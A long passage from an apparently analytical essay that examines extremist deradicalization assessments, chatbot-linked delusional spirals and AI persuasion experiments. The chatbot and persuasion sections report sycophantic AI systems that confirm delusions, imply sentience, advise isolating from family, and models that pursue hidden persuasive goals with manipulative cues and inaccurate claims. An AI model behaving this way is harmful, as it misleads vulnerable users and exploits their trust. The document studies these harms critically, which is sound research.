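Low reoffending is even weaker evidence of changed belief. Some people stay out of trouble because the police are watching them or their group has collapsed, while others reoffend undetected. Most of Horgan's interviewees would have counted as successes by this measure. Horgan and Braddock (*Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, 2010) also ask whether the public would accept any reoffending rate, since a single attack can outweigh hundreds of releases without incident.

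In August 2025, Valdebenito and Eisner published plans in *Protocol* for a statistical review of programmes against violent radicalization. The review will look at both extremist beliefs and behaviour. Analysing the two separately would show whether programmes that change behaviour also change what people say they believe.

### What assessors look for

Many prison services use checklists to judge individuals. The Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, or VERA-2R, has 34 main indicators covering beliefs, social ties, intentions, history, abilities, motives, and signs that the risk has fallen. Assessors rate each one as low, moderate or high, then make an overall judgment instead of adding up a score. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the ERG22+, which has 22 factors covering a person's engagement with an extremist group or cause, intent to cause harm, and capability to do so.

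Both tools require assessors to decide how much of what a prisoner says to believe, though neither can detect lies. These are the VERA-2R's six signs of lower risk, each with other possible explanations.

| Sign of lower risk | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| **Reinterpreting the ideology** | The prisoner has learned which interpretation the staff prefer. |
| **Rejecting violence as a means** | He thinks violence would fail at present, or wants to go home. |
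| **Seeing the enemy differently** | He has stopped using hostile language in front of staff. |
| **Taking part in a programme** | Attendance improves his chances of release. |
| **Community support for non-violence** | Other people's views may have had no effect on his. |
| **Family support for non-violence** | His relatives may be sincere and mistaken about him. |

A prisoner who wants to deceive can fake the first four signs. Acts that require a sacrifice, such as testifying against former comrades, ought to be better evidence, but rewarding them makes them less reliable. Italy offered members of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, shorter sentences or amnesty for such testimony, which gave them a reason to testify whether or not they had changed their minds. Horgan notes that some witnesses lied and courts convicted innocent people.

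Belton and Cherney (2024), in *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*, used the VERA-2R to rate 50 Australian extremists from court records and other public sources. The sample included 37 people who had committed or prepared violence and 13 who had supported extremism in other ways, such as by raising money. The two researchers rated the cases separately and agreed well on most indicators, with an average of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least, at 0.45, on "susceptibility to influence, control or indoctrination", the indicator closest to manipulation.

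Raters judged 57% of the violent group to be high risk, compared with 31% of the non-violent group. A high rating was therefore about 1.8 times as common among violent extremists, which makes it weak evidence that someone is violent, and with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. All 50 people were committed to an ideology that justifies violence, so in this sample that commitment did not help distinguish the two groups (its likelihood ratio was 1).

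The study also looked back at people whose actions were already on record. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools, published up to the end of 2021, and none of the research on accuracy had assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. The review also shows how much agreement between assessors can drop outside research. Two experienced researchers who applied the ERG22+ to 50 cases reached an agreement of 0.93, but 33 trained practitioners reached only 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. So a prisoner's rating may depend a good deal on who assesses him.

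Spain's DRAVY-3, a tool for assessing jihadist prisoners, looks more accurate. Lobato, Chiclana and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Risk of Violent Extremism in Prisons* that it identified 83% of the most dangerous inmates and correctly cleared 67% of the others. But too few had reoffended to use reoffending as the standard, so the study relied on prison experts' judgments of who was dangerous. If a prisoner had deceived the experts and the tool also rated him as safe, that error would have counted as a correct result. The tool also counts some religious practices, such as purification rites, as signs of radicalization. A man who gave up violence but remained devout could therefore score worse on those items than one who still supported violence but stopped praying in front of the guards.

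### Why most alarms would be false

If few prisoners were feigning change, even a much better assessment could be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Suppose that 1,000 people complete a programme, 50 of them are only pretending to have changed, and an assessment is right 80% of the time about both groups. It would correctly flag 40 of the pretenders, but it would also wrongly flag 190 of the other 950 people.

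| | Flagged as feigning | Accepted as sincere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feigning** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Sincere** | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| **Total** | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 people flagged, about 17%, are feigning. If the authorities kept all 230 in prison, they would be holding 190 people who had told the truth and would still release 10 who were feigning.

A second assessment of the 230 might help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would flag 70 people, of whom 32, or nearly half, were feigning. But the two-step process would miss 18 of the original 50. In practice the two assessments would probably make many of the same mistakes, because a well-rehearsed story can convince two psychologists and a sincere man who explains himself badly can fail to convince either of them.

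The example also assumes that the assessment is right 80% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, because there is no independent record of who was feigning. Psychologists who study faked mental illness address this problem by asking volunteers to fake symptoms and comparing them with real patients. Researchers could ask former extremists to describe either their real change of mind or an invented one, and see whether assessors could tell the difference. But the volunteers would not be lying to get out of prison, so they might try less hard.

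Feigning is also different from being dangerous. Many of the 50 might never hurt anyone, while someone who has sincerely changed can change back.

### London Bridge and Vienna

After a terrorist attack by someone who had taken part in a rehabilitation programme, people tend to assume that he fooled the experts. The Chief Coroner's *Inquests Arising from the Deaths in the Fishmongers' Hall Terror Attack* (2021) partly supports this assumption about the London Bridge attack of 2019. The attacker, Usman Khan, had gone to prison for trying to set up a militant training camp in Kashmir. In April 2018 a prison psychologist assessed him with the ERG22+ and found a high risk that he would return to extremism. His probation officer rated the danger to the public as very high, and shortly before his release there was intelligence that he intended to carry out an attack.

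Meanwhile, Khan was taking courses with Learning Together, a University of Cambridge initiative in which students and prisoners study side by side. After his release in December 2018 he appeared to obey his licence conditions and avoided old associates. Officials gradually relaxed his curfew, and a priority investigation by the security service and police found nothing significantly suspicious. On 29 November 2019 he went to a Learning Together event at Fishmongers' Hall with knives in his bag and killed Saskia Jones and Jack Merritt.

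The formal assessments had therefore warned about Khan, but his later conduct reassured people. That conduct was poor evidence of reform, because an unreformed released prisoner also has good reason to obey the rules when breaking them would send him back to prison. If 90% of reformed prisoners and 75% of unreformed ones complied for the first few months, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. The Independent's *More people may die in terrorist attacks unless prisoners are managed differently* reports that the inquest jury found a "blindspot" about the risk from Khan, caused by his status as a "poster boy" for Learning Together.

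One of the exit workers Maiberg interviewed said that clients find it very hard to trick someone who knows them well. Khan had been in contact with Learning Together for two years. He may not have been pretending all that time, since he also lost his mentors, failed to find work and became isolated in his last months. But intelligence from before his release suggests that he had not simply reformed and then relapsed.

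The claim of deception is weaker in the Vienna case. On 2 November 2020, a 20-year-old man killed four people in the city. A court had sentenced him to 22 months in prison for trying to join Islamic State, and he was released on 5 December 2019 after serving two thirds of the sentence. According to ORF's *Expertin fordert Plan für Reintegration* (2020), the interior minister, Karl Nehammer, said that the attacker had deceived the justice system's deradicalization programme. Die Presse's *Der harte Kampf gegen die Propaganda der Jihadisten* (2020) reports that the programme's results had apparently looked encouraging before his release.

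By the following summer, however, the programme's staff do not seem to have been fooled. According to a timeline in an Austrian parliamentary question, they reported in mid-July that he was not deradicalized, had grown a Salafist beard and was building up his muscles. Days later he went to Bratislava to buy ammunition. Austria's ombudsman board, the Volksanwaltschaft, found in its *Sonderbericht zum Terroranschlag 2020* (2023) that the security authorities did not tell prosecutors about the attempt. An official commission's final report was sharply critical of the authorities, according to Vindobona's *Vienna Terror Attack* (2021).

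The justice minister, Alma Zadić, defended the attacker's early release on the grounds that a court could not otherwise have ordered him to see probation officers and attend the programme. If he had served the full 22 months, he would have left prison in July 2020 with no such conditions, more than three months before the attack.

### Do state programmes pass their own tests?

A change of mind can be sincere even when the process that produced it was unfair. This was true of some Westerners who went through thought reform in China. People who condemn that process should judge their own governments' deradicalization programmes by the same standards.

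A prison programme meets some of the criteria for manipulation. Its participants can't leave, which is how Schein defined coercive persuasion, and the staff control whom they meet and write their assessments. A government can answer that it locked these people up for their crimes, not to convert them, which is a good answer until their prison sentences end. In Australia, the VERA-2R risk assessment helps decide whether to keep terrorist offenders in detention after that point. Its indicators include "rejection of democratic society and values" and "hostility to national identity", so a prisoner who answers honestly may hurt his chances of release. If a religious group held members until they gave the right answers, it would obviously be manipulating them.

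Defenders of state programmes can reply that it makes an important difference to be open about aims and leave room to disagree. The people who recruited David Molko to the Unification Church denied any religious connection, whereas a prisoner who meets a cleric in a deradicalization programme can know from the start what the cleric wants. Mentors can also argue without demanding agreement. One youth worker told Maiberg that he and a boy from Afghanistan taught each other, because the boy knew things about Afghanistan that the youth worker did not. Maiberg's interviewees also work with people who come voluntarily.

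This is a strong defence of that kind of mentoring, but it applies to a prison programme only if prisoners can disagree safely. They should be able to say that they still want a religious state, or still think their side's grievances were just, without losing their release dates. They should also know who will read what they say, and be able to consult clerics or advisers whom the government did not choose.

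Governments can't let prisoners speak freely about everything. If a prisoner says that he plans to kill someone, staff have to report it, and they can reasonably worry about a man who thinks such killings are justified. But the more a prisoner can lose by admitting what he thinks, the weaker his professed change of mind is as evidence. A programme could ease this conflict by employing mentors who report threats but not opinions. Release boards would then know less about prisoners' beliefs, but prisoners would have less reason to rehearse what they tell their mentors.

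## What happens when a chatbot leads someone to a revelation?

A chatbot can help produce a revelation that nobody planned, whereas recruiters, deprogrammers and prison clerics all set out to change someone's mind. Since early 2025, some people have come to believe, after weeks of talking with a chatbot, that they had found a spiritual truth, made a scientific breakthrough or woken a conscious being.

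*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises two cases that the New York Times reported. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions continued to grow.

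### Spiralism

Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Lopez found that a user would typically announce that a character, or *persona*, had "awakened" in ChatGPT, then begin posting on its behalf. The posts were mostly machine-written manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness, and Lopez calls the loose religion they express *spiralism*. Some users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. When Lopez tried a few, they worked about half the time.

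Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mainly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had updated that model on 27 March. Users also credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the rise had begun. The timing suggests that changes to the product mattered, but it doesn't show how much, because users were also copying one another's prompts.

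In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Because that guess is based on people who posted publicly, it is weak evidence of how common the experience is among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether these were more common among spiralists than among other people who discuss AI consciousness on Reddit.

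Lopez thought psychosis was the exception and many cases were fairly benign, but called most cases parasitic because the personas reinforced false beliefs. One commenter objected that a user who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to help it. The commenter wrote that leaving out this belief was like describing Christianity as a text that infects its hosts. Lopez replied that a relationship can harm people whatever their motives, and that the chatbots had inflated users' sense of their own importance. The commenter was right that these users had reasons, but whether the process respected their reasoning depends on where those reasons came from, and they often came from the chatbot's messages about itself.

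### Who reports being harmed

The press often calls the more serious cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause the condition. Much of the evidence comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel AI has harmed them. It had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote.

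Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that the group had collected through its website. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote the rest. Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions. Of these, 46% involved a belief that the AI was conscious, 18% religion, 17% mystical ideas about technology and 16% a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. A report could fall under more than one theme.

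Among users who wrote about themselves, 55% reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis and 8% reported a psychotic disorder. Prior illness may explain some cases, though the survey could not confirm any diagnosis. People close to users mentioned social isolation in about 84% of their reports, compared with 31% of users' own reports. People may notice a partner's withdrawal more readily than their own, but Morrin and colleagues suggest that families may also have reported the more severe cases.

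They warn that the reports can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, and nobody checked their accounts. The clinicians agreed only moderately about who had been deluded (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

Believing that a chatbot is conscious isn't necessarily a delusion. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reserves its most extreme category for beliefs that become entangled with ideas such as salvation or AI omniscience, and notes that few clinically documented cases exist.

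### Asking a chatbot for spiritual advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about God or grief are looking for something more ordinary than a revelation. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes a family in Chennai who lost a 27-year-old woman in a car crash. A well-known guru told her mother that karma had caused the death. The family turned to ChatGPT, which they found less judgmental, and later found a human guru they liked. They wanted comfort, and none of them claimed a unique revelation.

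*The GPT Oracle* (Fortune, 2026), by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, compares chatbots to oracles. Keane and Tewari argue that people grant authority to both partly because nobody can see how they reach their answers. According to the headline, one in ten Americans is reviving prophecy, but that figure comes from a Pew survey about using chatbots for emotional support or companionship, so it doesn't measure how many people have had a revelation.

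### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Ordinary conversations would be a better guide than complaints to how often this happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Software screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a Claude model then graded the rest on scales that included *reality distortion potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs.

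| Grade | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| **None** | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| **Mild** | Flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass |
| **Moderate** | Endorses a questionable belief or gives biased information |
| **Severe** | Confirms a delusion or makes up information |

More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

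Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day if the same rate applied. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They consider this a lower bound, since users may adopt a false belief without showing it in the chat. Neither percentage is the share of users affected, because one person can have many conversations.

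To protect privacy, the researchers read machine-written summaries of similar conversations. In one set, users came to believe they were prophets, time travellers or divine incarnations. In another, they came to believe they had made breakthroughs in physics or mathematics. Users who had adopted distorted beliefs made remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" and "the puzzle pieces are fitting together". These are insight reports, which people with warranted beliefs could also have made.

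The grades describe how the chatbot behaved and don't always show whether the user was wrong. In some conversations, the chatbot declared a user's spouse abusive after hearing only one side. Some of those spouses probably were abusive, so a user could reach a true conclusion, and even have good evidence for it, in a conversation the software graded as risky.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a romantic message the chatbot had drafted. Some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me".

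The ratings show that approval is poor evidence that a conversation left someone better informed. They don't establish that people like distortion at first and regret it once they act. The software identified actions that went against users' values partly by looking for regret, so low ratings were to be expected. Most people who acted on false beliefs, including some who ended relationships, still held those beliefs, and nobody followed up with them later.

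### How agreement builds conviction

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree and flatter *sycophancy*. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational user.

Suppose Nadia, the nurse in the earlier examples, never went on the burnout course. Instead she asks a chatbot whether debts from past lives could explain her exhaustion, and she starts out undecided. Each round of the model has four steps:

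1. Nadia states an opinion. If she is 70% confident in the idea, there is a 70% chance that she speaks in its favour.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts, each of which counts for or against the idea.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whichever best supports what she just said.
4. Nadia treats the reply as a randomly chosen fact and updates her confidence accordingly.

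In the main simulations, 60% of the facts favour the idea if it is true and 40% if it is false. A favourable fact therefore multiplies Nadia's odds by 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. One raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, five raise it to 88%, and twelve raise it above 99%. In practice, unfavourable facts would cancel some of these out.

If the idea were false, an impartial chatbot would report a favourable fact in 40% of rounds. A sycophantic one has two facts to choose from, so it could report a favourable one in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.60²). If Nadia kept speaking in favour of the idea for 100 rounds, she would hear about 64 facts for it and 36 against. She would become almost certain of the false idea even though every fact she heard was true.

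She mistakenly counts the replies as independent evidence when they depend on what she said. If she knew that the chatbot always chose the fact she wanted, she would give favourable facts less weight and unfavourable ones more, and the 36 would outweigh the 64. Real users make a similar mistake. Sharma and colleagues found that users in the conversations about cosmic identities treated each endorsement as independent confirmation and often cited other chatbots' replies as further proof.

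In the model, the chatbot supports whichever view Nadia voices, and nobody is trying to convince her of either one. Early chance differences in what she says can therefore decide which view she ends up with. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. In their most extreme version, the chatbot always flattered the user and could invent facts. Half of the simulated users became at least 99% confident in the false answer, and the other half became equally confident in the true one without having better evidence.

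Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. When the chatbot could only state true facts, fewer users became confidently wrong, but a sycophantic chatbot still misled more of them than an impartial one. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, especially when it flattered them often enough to be obvious. When the researchers combined the remedies, a chatbot that selected true facts misled warned users more than one that made facts up, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

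The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to produce false certainty, but not that it caused any real case. Its simulated users face one yes-or-no question and never ask a friend or open a book. Real people can do both, though they also get tired and lonely, unlike the simulated users.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion and tested it on people. In their analysis, a chatbot gives each person an example that fits whatever hypothesis that person voices. Averaged over many people, belief in each hypothesis stays exactly where it was:

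E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d₀* is the evidence people started with, and *d₁* is the chatbot's example. If 60% of people favour one hypothesis and 40% another, both sides grow more confident, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

In the experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. Over three rounds, a chatbot showed them more examples. When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, about as few as with a version the researchers had told to confirm each guess (8.4%). The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. The task took about five minutes and nobody had any stake in the answer, so the experiment shows how the mechanism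 works but not whether it can sustain a religion.

### Evidence from people who spiralled

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled each message, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of their messages were labelled sycophantic, but this category included messages that just summarised what the user had said.

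The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no logs from contented users for comparison. If chatbots praise everyone's ideas this lavishly, we can't use that praise to predict who will be harmed.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when chatbots could influence users than when influence ran only from users to chatbots. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded fast. The chatbot's effect on the user started weaker but became the larger of the two after about two turns. Added up over time, the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, which could keep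 a delusion going through long stretches of conversation.

This is evidence that chatbots help sustain delusions, but something else could have produced the same pattern. A user who was becoming manic, for example, might have written leading questions one hour and delusional statements the next, whatever the chatbot replied. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that radio and television have shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. They consider it unethical to run an experiment that exposes vulnerable people to such replies. These studies also shouldn't count as separate confirmations, because the Human Line Project supplied many of the logs as well as Morrin's 185 reports.

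One commenter on Lopez's post described several months of high energy, little appetite and mystical thinking, which they believed were a new kind of trance. Another replied that it sounded like textbook mania and urged the person to see a psychologist. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that explanations based on sycophancy focus too narrowly on beliefs. Changes in sleep, mood and relationships may matter as much, and an account of how people weigh evidence leaves them out.

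### Which process markers still apply?

A user who spirals while talking to a chatbot usually hasn't met a recruiter. Nobody escorts them to the bathroom or punishes them for leaving, and they can close the window at any time. Lifton's criteria and scales that measure group abuse would therefore miss much of what happened. Several process markers still apply, though, and the chat log provides a word-for-word record in which to look for them, which is rarely available for a weekend retreat.

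*Deception about identity* is the clearest example. When a chatbot tells a user that it believes in them "with every ounce of my soul", the user may believe it has feelings and reason sensibly from that false premise, much as guests did when recruiters hid the Unification Church's name. This could be manipulation even if no one at the company intended it. Klenk argues that influence can be manipulative if its designer doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons, and training a chatbot on approval alone might fit this description.

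An investigator can also look for messages that dismiss counterevidence or claim that the chatbot understands the user better than anyone else does. Moore and colleagues have a label for each. Advice to cut off family, which Torres received, is an even stronger warning sign.

*Isolation* is harder to interpret, because nobody has to impose it. In the logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages, and long hours with a chatbot leave less time for people who might disagree. But loneliness can also precede the chatbot use. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot in Morrin's reports. Some spiralists also met other people through online communities, though mostly people who shared their beliefs.

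*Exit costs* can exist without any threat. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, according to Lopez. OpenAI restored the model within days. Someone who expects that kind of loss has a reason not to examine the belief closely.

None of these markers shows that a user's conclusion is false. Lopez thought that some personas had helped users, in at least one case by preventing suicide. People can also use a chatbot to recognise a real problem in their lives or find a valid proof. Other mathematicians can check the proof regardless of what the chatbot wrote about the person who found it.

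A user can also test whether the chatbot's praise is informative by opening a new conversation and presenting the opposite idea just as enthusiastically. Batista and Griffiths observe that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming answer whether someone asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If the chatbot would have praised the idea whether it was right or wrong, its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence that the idea is right.

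## What do AI persuasion evaluations measure?

Most randomized experiments on AI persuasion measure how far opinions move. Researchers decide at random who talks to a persuasive chatbot so that they can estimate how much a group's opinions would have changed anyway. They can't learn this from chat logs, which only record the conversation. Both reasoning and manipulation can move opinions, so some researchers now measure the chatbot's conduct as well.

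### A standard evaluation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three typical persuasion experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular view. Participants could stop after two exchanges but averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. Then they rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

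The experiments include a control group because ratings can drift for reasons other than the conversation. If ratings rise from 50 to 61 in the chatbot group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the conversation accounts for 9 of the 11 points. The average effect in these experiments was about 9 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

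An average change in belief does not show who moved. A gain of 10 points could mean that 100 people all went from 60 to 70, or that 20 people went from 30 to 80 and the other 80 stayed where they were. Only in the second case did anyone change sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured changes in confidence separately from changes of side in an experiment with 304 people. Highly confident AI responses changed how sure people were of their views, but moderately confident ones were better at getting them to switch sides. Some people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it, and a change score could make them look as if they had resisted it.

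The score also doesn't measure whether the belief is true or how the person was persuaded. If Nadia's rating of the teaching about past lives rose from 10 to 80, her change would be 70 points whether the organisers had shown her sound evidence or a forged study.

Experimenters also ensure that a persuasive conversation takes place, which might not happen in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved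 another group by 0.36.

About 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the rest was about 0.057, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. But the hidden arguments were usually passing remarks, so the comparison does not show that secrecy weakens an argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems reasonable for political subjects that people rarely raise, but it is less reassuring about people who choose to discuss one idea with a chatbot for weeks, as many of those who developed delusions did.

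### Facts and accuracy

Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

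The claims became less accurate as they became more numerous, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that chatbots persuade by reasoning. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. A person would therefore encounter six or seven inaccurate claims in a conversation, and few people would check them all.

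The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they also found no evidence that false claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. People may respond to the amount of apparent evidence and be unable to tell, during a short conversation, how much of it is true.

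Fact-checking can identify false claims, which a change score doesn't measure, but it would miss a biased selection of true facts like the one in Chandra and colleagues' model.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured conduct and results separately. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They count an attempt at manipulation as a harm even if it fails.

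They assigned each participant at random to one of three groups:

- **Explicit steering:** The model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- **Covert goal only:** The model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Flip cards:** Participants turned over cards with written arguments and did not talk to a model.

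The cards favoured one side too, so the experiments compare a persuasive chatbot with persuasive text, not with silence.

In the public policy experiments, the model argued for or against a policy. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition and give part of their bonus payment to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and invest some of their bonus. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements, one stronger but more likely to cause side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups.

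These choices show whether people act on a new opinion as well as report one. Reported opinions and actions did not always match. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to action, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

The researchers looked for eight cues. The examples in this table are invented and show a chatbot arguing for a charge on driving into a city.

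| Cue | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| **Appeal to guilt** | "Children are ill because you won't take the bus." |
| **Appeal to fear** | "The next person to collapse from the fumes could be you." |
| **Othering and maligning** | "Only selfish people oppose this." |
| **Doubt about one's environment** | "You can't trust anything the local papers print." |
| **Doubt about one's perception** | "You only think the traffic is bearable." |
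| **False promise** | "Your journey will take half as long by next week." |
| **Pressure to conform** | "All your neighbours have already agreed." |
| **False urgency or scarcity** | "This is your last chance to have a say." |

An AI judge searched for the cues in the policy conversations, the only conversations on which the team had checked the judge's accuracy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% when the model had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate.

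The effects on participants differed much less. This table shows the significant differences between the three groups.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing belief strengthened** | Both chatbots beat the cards | Explicit steering did best, then covert goal, then cards | Covert goal did worse than the cards |
| **Belief reversed** | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | Explicit steering beat the other two |
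| **Agreed to sign or seek advice** | Both chatbots beat the cards | None | None |
| **Committed money** | None | Both chatbots beat the cards | None |

Explicit steering had a clear advantage over a covert goal on only two of the twelve outcomes. It had no clear advantage in public policy, even though the cues there were more than three times as common under explicit steering.

The scoring could have hidden some real differences. People who began on the other side counted as persuaded only if they crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 10 to 45 did not. The health results may also partly reflect the cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group and which were unusually persuasive.

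### Pressure and successful influence

In the policy experiments, people who faced more pressure did not change their minds more often. An investigator who counted guilt trips and threats would therefore learn little about how many people had changed their minds. Finding little pressure would not be reassuring either, because the model with only a covert goal also influenced people.

Pressure can still be a process marker. A recruiter who terrifies a guest has treated the guest badly even if the guest goes home unconvinced. But we can't estimate a likelihood ratio for pressure from these experiments, because both chatbots had hidden goals and there was no chatbot with an open goal for comparison. Honest persuaders use some of the same cues. For example, a doctor who describes lung cancer to a smoker is appealing to fear.

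Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other people and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with more change in belief. The researchers randomised the model's instructions, not its use of each cue in each conversation, so these associations don't show that crude pressure backfires or that subtler tactics work. For example, the model may have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting.

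Imagine that 100 users are open to persuasion and 100 are stubborn. The chatbot appeals to fear with 20 of the open users and 60 of the stubborn ones. Half of the open users and a tenth of the stubborn ones change their minds, whether or not the chatbot tries to frighten them.

| | Heard an appeal to fear | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Open users who changed their minds** | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| **Stubborn users who changed their minds** | 6 of 60 | 4 of 40 |
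| **All users who changed their minds** | 16 of 80 (20%) | 44 of 120 (37%) |

In this example, fear seems to make people much harder to persuade, even though it has no effect. The positive correlations have the same problem, since a chatbot might malign opponents more freely when the user already dislikes them. The team also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the correlations could be due to chance.

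A better experiment would give two groups the same arguments and give one group a single added cue, such as doubt about news sources. The result would be worth knowing because people may notice and resist pressure that makes them feel frightened or guilty, but someone who has stopped trusting every outside source has lost a way to find out that they are wrong. That would fit Begby's account of evidential pre-emption.

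### Detecting tactics and predicting belief change

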